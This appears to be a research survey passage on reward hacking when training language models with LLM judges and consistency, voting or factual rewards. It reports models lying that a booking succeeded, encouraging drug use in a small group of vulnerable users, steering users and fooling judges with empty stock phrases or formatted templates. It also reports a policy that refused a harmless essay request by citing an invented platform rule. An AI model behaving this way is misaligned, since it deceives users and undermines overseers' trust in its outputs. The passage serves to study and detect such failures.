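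A scorer with too little context can also miss problems within a conversation. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a companion chatbot with a reward for sounding human. They found that a reward model trained on isolated lines led to replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. The persona simulator that gave irrelevant answers in its 50-turn interview had also been trained on the verdicts of a judge that was given one line at a time.

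### Changing the simulated user

A model rewarded for how a simulated user responds can raise its reward by changing the user. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model to find out whether a simulated student preferred stories or hands-on activities. A classifier estimated the probability of each preference from the conversation, and the teacher received a bonus based on these estimates in addition to a general reward for good teaching.

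One version of the bonus rewarded the classifier's certainty, whether or not its guess was right. In a sample conversation, a student says they love stories and games, and the teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too." The student soon says they learn best by doing things, so the classifier can be certain. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". Any learning style would have earned the bonus as long as the student seemed to clearly prefer it, and they don't describe hands-on learning as easier to teach.

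When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged how well teachers adapted to each kind of student, it preferred the certainty-trained teacher to one trained without a bonus in 96% of comparisons for hands-on students, but in only 0.5% for students who liked stories. When it judged general conversation quality and was not given the student's preference, it still chose the certainty-trained teacher 64.75% of the time. The teacher without a bonus also steered some students, so the general reward contributed to the problem. Rewarding correct guesses worked much better, and the best of these versions beat the teacher without a bonus in 94.5% of comparisons for students who liked stories.

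A bonus for correct guesses can still make a conversation too long. Suppose the classifier starts at 50% for the student's true preference, reaches 90% after the first exchange and stays there. If the bonus on every turn is the amount above 50%, each turn adds 0.4, so five turns total 2.0 and ten total 4.0. A bonus for the *increase* in accuracy totals 0.4 regardless of the conversation's length. Wan and colleagues did find that the per-turn bonus led to longer conversations. It may have made them more repetitive too. In one sample, the teacher keeps proposing variations on stories about bookworms, and the student keeps saying how much fun it is.

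In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some simulated users of a therapy chatbot rated the model highly when it encouraged their harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change.

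### When leaving something out is rewarded

Another experiment by Williams and colleagues produced behavior closer to evasion. A user asks the model to book a ticket, for example, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give poor ratings when the model reports the error. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea, or to ask for more details as if nothing had happened.

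Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter caught false statements more reliably than diversions, and admitting the error still lowered approval, so diversion was the best option left. The filter checked for harm, not consistency, but a consistency judge that catches contradictions and allows changes of subject would create a similar incentive.

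These results fit a simple account of what a model can gain or lose by adding one more statement to a reply, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

| Score | Effect of one more statement |
|---|---|
| Completeness, compared with a real reply | Can raise the score, can't lower it |
| User approval | Can raise or lower the score, depending on what the user likes |
| Absence of contradictions | Can lower the score, can't raise it |

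A completeness score therefore favours long replies, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. An approval score favours praise and agreement, but it can also favour leaving out what the user doesn't want to hear, such as that a booking failed. It may also favour stock reassurance like "I'm here for you", which rarely offends anyone, over a specific comment about someone's troubles, which can be wrong. Only the last score penalises making statements at all, whatever the user thinks of them.

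Rewards learned from human preferences are harder to classify in the table because they can combine all these pressures. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes both overly cautious and overly verbose replies among its examples of reward hacking in general dialogue. A model trained for consistency could likewise evade questions about itself while giving long-winded answers to everything else, so the average length of its replies is a poor indicator of evasiveness.

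## Rewards for agreement and factual precision outside conversation

Researchers can check answers to maths problems and factual questions, which makes it easier to see when reward and real quality diverge. Two rewards used in this work resemble a consistency score. A model receives one when its answers to the same question agree, and the other when evidence supports its claims. Both have led models to give high-scoring answers that didn't address the question. However, the factual reward also made answers more detailed, which is not what a simple theory of evasion predicts.

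### Majority-vote rewards

A model can train on maths problems without an answer key by attempting each problem many times and treating its most common answer as correct. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. This kind of vote helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers, the vote will nearly always pick the right one.

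In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, with 32 attempts per problem. At its peak, accuracy on unseen competition problems was about double the starting level. With two of the three training sets, the model roughly matched one trained on the true answers. With the third, a hard collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The KL coefficient, 0.001, was too small to keep the model close to its starting point.

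After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with some incoherent text and the number 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, although the answer is 8. Because all its attempts agreed, each earned the full reward. Solving every problem correctly would have earned the same reward, but giving the same answer every time is much easier when the problems are hard.

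The damage can also be milder. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with true answers as the reward for another 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained directly on the problems of a 2024 maths competition. Agreement rose much faster with voting, and accuracy levelled off once agreement reached its ceiling. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with voting, but reached 62.7% with the true answers.

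One remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried was to take the votes once, from the untrained model, and keep those labels fixed. Training became stable because the model could no longer raise its score by changing which answer counted as correct. A persona is also a fixed reference. A simulator playing Ruth, the retired nurse in the earlier examples, can't make Leeds the wrong answer by repeatedly saying York. Line-to-line consistency is closer to voting, since it compares the model's lines with other lines it wrote. A simulator trained on that score could collapse more easily than one trained on persona consistency, though even a fixed persona doesn't rule out vague replies.

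The second remedy was to train on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Agreement soon reached about 90%, which left little more reward to gain, and accuracy held up through three passes over the data. This suggests that a consistency reward is more dangerous when it is hard to earn honestly, and that it is fairly safe if the model only has to look at its prompt.

### Correct working, wrong answer

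The model that answered "espionage" had lost the ability to write sensible text, so a developer would notice quickly. A later experiment produced a subtler failure. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used majority voting to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

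In one attempt from step 846, the model still correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gives 0 as its final answer. In another, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both attempts earned the full reward because the reward depended only on whether the final answers matched, and all the attempts at each question ended in 0.

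Something similar could happen to a dialogue model that reasons before it replies, though nobody has reported such a case for a consistency reward. The model might correctly note in its reasoning that Ruth has two dogs and then reply with something pleasant about pets. A test of whether the model knows its persona would miss this, so an evaluation has to include the replies.

Not every model collapsed. Rahman and colleagues found that a Qwen model with extra maths training improved on both maths and science with voting, while their other off-the-shelf models failed. A small Llama model also improved if they first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, but not on final solutions alone. They think what matters is whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. If dialogue is similar, a simulator that already plays its role well would be less likely to respond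 to a consistency reward by giving replies with little content.

### Why agreement rewards converge on one answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that maximising a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, or slightly below 1 with a KL penalty. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes confidently wrong. The proof treats each question separately, so it explains why the attempts at one question converge but not why a model would give the same answer to different questions. Shared weights probably contribute to the second effect, because a pattern learned on one question can spread to others. Zhang and colleagues also note that a model could earn the majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every maths problem, which is close to what Rahman and colleagues later observed.

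In dialogue, developers sometimes want a model to converge on one answer. Ruth's persona doesn't give the age of her dog Fern, so no age is correct, but Ruth should give the same one every time. Suppose an untrained model gives four different replies when someone asks how old Fern is. One possible reward for each reply is the share of the other replies that give the same answer. Another is the share that it doesn't contradict.

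| Reply | Share of attempts | Reward for the same answer | Reward for no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fourteen." | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "Twelve." | 30% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "Ten." | 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "She's getting on a bit." | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The first reward trains Ruth to say fourteen, which is a good outcome. The second gives the vague reply the highest score because it is compatible with every age, even though it is the rarest reply. The vague reply keeps this advantage as long as the specific answers disagree. A majority vote can therefore lead to a constant answer without favouring a vague one, while a check for contradictions favours vagueness from the start. The maths experiments are better evidence about formulaic replies than about evasive ones.

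### Paying for variety

Developers can try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, meaning any term that keeps the model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong it has to be in a simplified model of training on a single question. In one case, the reward is the chance that another attempt gives the same answer, and a term with strength *c* pulls the model towards giving all *n* possible answers equal probability. There are three regimes:

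- If *c* is below 1/*n*, only policies with one dominant answer are stable.
- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), the model always ends up giving every answer equal probability.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. Neither extreme is attractive, since a model that gives ten answers with equal probability is guessing.

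A bonus for rare answers works differently. Suppose there are *G* attempts, and an answer that appears *N* times earns a bonus of *c* ln(*G*/*N*) on top of the majority reward. Near collapse, *G* − 1 attempts agree and one differs. Each attempt in the majority earns 1 + *c* ln(*G*/(*G* − 1)), and the odd one out earns *c* ln *G*. The odd one out does better when

$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. Hwang and Hwang tested it on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the untrained model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model's answers had collapsed onto one answer for 66–79% of the tracked problems after 200 steps. A bonus of strength 0.6 cut this to at most 2%. The same bonus had almost no effect when added after GRPO had divided the scores by their standard deviation, and answers to 62–77% of the problems collapsed.

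The bonus prevented collapse but made single attempts less accurate. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But a single attempt was right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. Hwang and Hwang also prove, again for a single question, that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability, so it can keep a correct answer available but can't overturn a wrong majority.

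A bonus for rare answers could be harmful when training a character. Ruth would earn it by giving Fern a different age each time, or by claiming to own a parrot. A dialogue developer would have to reward varied wording while keeping the facts fixed, but a bonus that only counts different answers rewards changed facts as well. It would also reward an unusual reply with no content as much as a detailed one.

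### Rewarding supported claims

Summarisation was an early use of rewards for factual consistency. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model when its summary followed from the source article. They warned that more consistent summaries might be less informative or more extractive, meaning that they copy the article instead of restating it. A model can earn the reward by copying because a copied sentence always follows from the article, just as a dialogue model can stay consistent by reciting its persona.

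Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a similar idea for long answers to factual questions, where there is no source text to copy. For each answer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracts the separate claims and checks them against web search results. If *F* of the *T* claims have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, W$$

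The first term is a slightly adjusted form of precision, the share of claims that have support, and the second rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use this third term to keep answers relevant and helpful.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained it with GRPO using different values of the weights λ and μ. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change.

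| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

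Rewarding factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to facts that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work "are not readily available", and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

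Under the scheme for political interviews, this answer would probably count as deflection. But it contains many checkable statements, so counting them would make it look informative.

### Why detail increased

The obvious way to maximise precision is to state one certain fact and stop. Chen and colleagues say that their models learned to shorten answers in this way, but their table shows that the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 when precision alone was rewarded. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 because the model made fewer than half as many unsupported ones.

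The extra 1 in the denominator explains part of this. A single correct claim earns only 1/2, while 50 correct claims earn 50/51, or 0.98. More generally, adding a claim that is correct with probability *p* raises the expected score if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Under a reward for factual precision, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right exceeds the answer's current score. If 24 of an answer's 39 claims are supported, its score is about 0.62, so any added claim with a better than 62% chance of being right raises the expected score. General facts about immigration law easily meet that threshold, while specific facts about a little-known lawyer may not. The reward can therefore make answers both longer and less relevant.

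Answers lost detail during the initial fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one, which cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised it again. The researchers also tried a method that learns from pairs of answers, choosing pairs of similar length so that the model couldn't gain by being brief. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%, so matching length didn't stop the model from drifting off the question.

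The detail bonus alone appears to have made relevance worse, but the bonus was very small. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The table has one result per setting, so part of the difference between the precision-only model and the one with the bonus may be chance variation between runs. The effect is clearer with a larger bonus. With the relevance term in place, raising λ to 0.1 produced 44.2 supported claims and pushed the win rate back below 50%.

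The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, even though the judge during training was the small original model. GPT-4o did the final comparison, so the gain wasn't limited to the judge that supplied the reward, but no people rated the answers.

### From facts to personas

A score for avoiding contradictions wouldn't directly encourage the same increase in detail, because a correct new claim can't raise the score. The factual reward is more like the entailment rewards in the earlier dialogue experiments. A model that answers a question about Leon Wildes by discussing immigration law strays from the topic, much like one that answers a remark about exercise by mentioning its two dogs.

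*One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to use chemistry software, tested a reward with the opposite gap. It measured only recall, the share of the necessary tool calls that the model made. The model made 18 calls per question when about three were needed, and half of them were repeats. In 97% of cases, it used up its allowance of calls without ever answering. Adding precision to the reward brought the number of calls back to about three and removed the problem. The equivalent for Ruth would be to reward her both for giving the information a question asks for and for getting it right.

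*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes image-and-text models that learned to exploit lopsided rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests, and others that converged on high-scoring templates whatever the input. The paper also examines whether reinforcement learning created such habits or only failed to correct them. The share of hacked outputs was higher among cases where training had raised the reward than in the full sample, so training did reinforce these habits.

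### Follow-up questions

These experiments show that a constant or generic answer can earn a high reward, and that models sometimes learn to give one during ordinary training. But each experiment scores answers to separate questions, with no follow-up turn in which a user could point out that the model hasn't explained who Leon Wildes is, or ask why it answered 0 to a question about sucrose.

A conversation partner could make such answers less rewarding, but only if the score takes the partner's questions into account. If a judge saw the whole conversation and checked whether each question was answered, Ruth would lose reward every time she avoided the subject of her dogs. The judge that Abdulhai and colleagues used in training couldn't make this check.

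Follow-up questions might even encourage evasion. If Ruth says that Fern is fourteen, her partner may ask when Ruth got her, what breed Fern is and who looks after her during holidays. Each answer is another chance to contradict something, whereas a vague first reply gives the partner less to ask about. A model trained on whole conversations could learn to discourage questions as well as dodge them. Single-question experiments can't show whether that happens.

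## How trained models exploit judges, and whether stronger judges help

An LLM judge can reward an evasive reply because it credits the reply with something it doesn't contain, or because the judge's criteria leave out part of what makes a reply good. Suppose a criterion requires Ruth to mention her two dogs. A judge that accepts "Pets bring so much to a home, don't they?" because the topic is right has made a mistake, and a more accurate judge would reject the reply. If the criterion is only that Ruth must not contradict her persona, even a perfect judge would pass the reply.

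In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's errors separately from omissions in the rubric, the written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none used in training, evaluated the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

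### Judge errors

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel judges.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, a growing share of the newly earned reward came from the judge's mistakes. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score didn't decline. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge's errors at a similar rate.

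The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or simply the right general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

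Vague replies could score higher because of the last two kinds of error, since a judge can read a lot into a general remark. "I do love my animals" might get credit as if it had mentioned two dogs. A stronger judge would make this mistake less often.

### Missing criteria

The strong judge didn't prevent a decline in overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained medical model's answers with the original model's. The panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

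The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to correctness or avoiding something undesirable. The trained model's answers became 2.8 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the evidence is correlational, because they didn't train on a rubric with different weights. A stronger judge reduced the damage. The medical model's overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science the falls were 1.65 and 0.31.

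A score for avoiding contradictions has the opposite imbalance from the experiment's criteria, because it gives no credit for anything a reply contains. The experiment supports the general idea that a policy neglects whatever the criteria leave out, but its policies wrote longer replies with more claims. The prediction that consistency training would push policies towards emptier replies is an inference from the direction of the imbalance.

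### Formulas learned in training

Some policies have become formulaic because a judge mistook certain phrases or layouts for answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge that compared its answers with reference answers. Training collapsed. Responses shrank to under 30 tokens and contained only stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking these responses as correct.

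Zhao and colleagues then gave other judges ten empty responses, some of them stock phrases and some just punctuation. These are average acceptance rates on one set of general questions:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% |

In both open-weight families, the larger judge accepted more empty responses. Making judges reason step by step or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had more success fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter judge on data that included 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The judge then accepted almost none of the empty responses and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

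Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped considerably, but a dialogue judge needs the question to check whether a reply answers it.

These judges mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can be much harder to fool this way. Lyu and colleagues tested judges on 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer to maths problems. A Qwen3.8 judge from 2026 accepted one kind on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the other 12 on none. But a Qwen3.6 judge from the same year accepted one meaningless answer on 85% of problems.

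A model can also fool a judge with a fixed template that looks like a careful answer. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case that turned up by accident in a set of 16 training runs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was learning to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a separate set of questions, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then jumped to about 95%. The model had adopted a layout with headings, bullet points and, in many answers, a section of invented background, but it hadn't learned the facts.

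Su checked 150 answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them correct, but 85% of those did not contain the reference answer. Only 6.7% of all 150 answers did. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, which doesn't match the post's table. The post also doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve.) Repeating the judgments five times gave almost the same scores, so random noise wasn't the cause. Adding similar formatting to other models' answers, without changing their content, raised their scores by 7–13 percentage points.

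The jump happened in only one of the 16 runs, and Su hasn't seen it again since switching to a much shorter grading prompt. Evaluating on new questions didn't expose the problem because the judge used in training also graded the new answers, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' persona study.

An older result is more extreme but less informative about training. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers was 86.5%. They had built the reply by hand and by automated search to confuse the judge about which text it was comparing. Constant replies that merely claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of comparisons. A policy is very unlikely to produce such an elaborate reply by chance, so training can miss a serious weakness in the judge.

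### Which loopholes a policy finds

Lyu and colleagues tested whether one can predict the first loophole that a policy will exploit. Before training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, they measured how often it produced each of the 14 patterns and how often the judge accepted that pattern. They multiplied the two rates by the number of responses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

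Here *N* is the number of responses, *p* the share that follow the pattern, and *a* the judge's acceptance rate. The result is the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern per step. The model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them occasionally.

At least one pattern took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to take off was always the one with the highest exposure. Predicting the first pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and predicting it from how often the policy tended to produce each pattern would have been right in 2. No pattern took off from an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step of 256 responses.

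Applying this rule to vague replies is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues studied wrong answers that a judge accepts by mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that Ruth starts out vague in 10% of her replies and that vague replies always pass. With 256 replies per step, the exposure is 25.6, about 13 times the lowest level at which a maths pattern spread rapidly. Even if only 1% of her replies were vague, the exposure would be 2.6. The threshold may well differ for dialogue, but vague replies are clearly common enough for the policy to discover.

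High exposure isn't enough if other replies pass just as often. GRPO reinforces a pattern only if it scores above average, so Lyu and colleagues also used a score that takes this into account:

$$\frac{p\,(a - q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where *q* is the share of all the policy's replies that the judge accepts. If Ruth's specific replies pass 70% of the time, *q* is 0.73 and the score for vague replies is about +0.06. If specific replies pass 99% of the time, the score falls to about +0.01.

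This matches another of their findings, that patterns increased sharply only when the policy was training on hard problems. In dialogue, the hard problems would be questions the persona doesn't cover or details from much earlier in the conversation. Ruth might stay specific about her dogs but become vague about her childhood.

Blocking the best loophole may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated training with a rule that rejected the pattern that had become common first. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

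### Telling exploitation from improvement

Without an answer key, a developer who sees a judge's score rise can't tell how much of the gain is real. Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding known biases to an LLM judge, so that replies with a certain feature earned a bonus, and recording the score with and without that bonus. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring replies with the feature had crossed a threshold.

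The damage was clearest on tests close to the training task. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. After training on health questions, it scored 47.4 without an added bias and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. In a parallel experiment on following instructions, the bonus also lowered scores on a test of that skill. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. Testing on another LLM-judged benchmark may therefore fail to reveal the problem.

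The policy learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and it emerged after 460 steps in one experiment and 478 in the other. Features about equally common in good and bad answers emerged within 68–116 steps. Under a consistency score, vagueness correlates with passing, so a policy might learn it early, though six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

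However, the gap between the two scores wouldn't reveal evasion, because a clean consistency judge would keep passing Ruth's vague lines. A developer would also have to track something the reward doesn't measure, such as the number of checkable statements per reply.

Another approach is to compare outputs from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that searches training logs for behaviors that have become more common. Without access to the clean scores, the agent dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, though it was 82 steps late in one run. Two simpler monitors that read the log one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Detecting formulaic replies requires the same kind of comparison.

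Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to give those answers without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The measure only tracks what the rubric describes, so it wouldn't reveal a missing criterion.

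### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, as a stand-in for people, and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores on a large set of answers. Some of these judges scored directly, while others also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used the Qwen judges to train three policies on general requests and evaluated the results with GPT-OSS-120B.

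Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric for each request prevented it. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored higher with GPT-OSS-120B, so the training appeared to have worked.

Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found the same strategy throughout. When a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy refused, claiming that the platform didn't allow it to write text. It then made up a rule that banned this exact request and praised its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave the response the top score. Rewording the judge's prompt to catch this strategy didn't work.

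The policy had become evasive and formulaic, yet a different judge also scored it highly. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses, which is a good reason to use a panel of judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. The two policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

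Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700–1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs ended at step 475, so their strong judge might have looked less robust in longer training, although the two set-ups differ too much to compare step counts directly.

The judge was wrong here, because nothing in its instructions supported refusing to write an essay. A contradiction check would accept a polite refusal from Ruth without any invented rules.

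### Accuracy on ordinary replies

Testing a judge on a fixed set of replies, which is how developers usually choose one, doesn't reliably predict what happens in training. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but didn't reason agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about as closely as an 8-billion-parameter judge that did reason (89.7 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge.

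*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found a similar mismatch in maths, where language models checked answers more accurately than fixed rules but were easier to exploit in training. Lyu and colleagues later compared two judges from that work on hard problems. In all three runs, the policy exploited the more accurate judge, which was right about 98% of the time. It exploited the other judge, which was right 93% of the time, in only one run.

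The format of the verdict also affects training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of tied replies. For a consistency judge, a finer scale could separate Ruth's specific answer from her vague one, but only if the judge's instructions say to reward detail. Otherwise the judge might rate the vague reply higher because it is safer.

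Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts and explanations agreed more often when it gave its verdict first. That order might have reduced the mismatches in Abdulhai and colleagues' sample lessons.

### Doubtful judges and blanket refusals

A judge can also cause evasion by wrongly rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7–8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At their default settings the judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter.

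One strict judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model answered 12 such questions correctly among its 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions and answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give, so training hadn't erased them.

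To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using verdicts from a judge at a more lenient setting. The model refused to name 5% of the new former-state capitals when all 12 answers passed and 90% when all 12 failed. It also refused to name most of the former-state capitals that its judges would have accepted.

A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, helped here. With it, neither model refused any question about a capital it had known. A majority vote of five smaller judges didn't help, because they were unsure about the same things, and the models still refused at least 85% of these questions.

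These were single questions with an explicit reward for not answering, but a contradiction score could create stronger pressure to avoid specifics. When "I don't know" earns 0.5 points, answering has the higher expected score whenever the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer. Under a contradiction score, a vague line that always passes earns the full point, so even a small chance that a specific line will fail makes vagueness the better choice. A judge that penalizes details missing from the persona, as Abdulhai and colleagues' judge did with Ethan's rescue story, might teach Ruth to avoid whole subjects.

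The average rate of evasion might not reveal this. Per 100 new questions, models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, while models trained with random rejections, set to abstain equally often, withheld 26.6. Only a breakdown by subject showed that one kind of question had almost stopped getting answers. For Ruth, a similar breakdown would count answered questions about her family, her work and her dogs separately.

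## What developers report from released models

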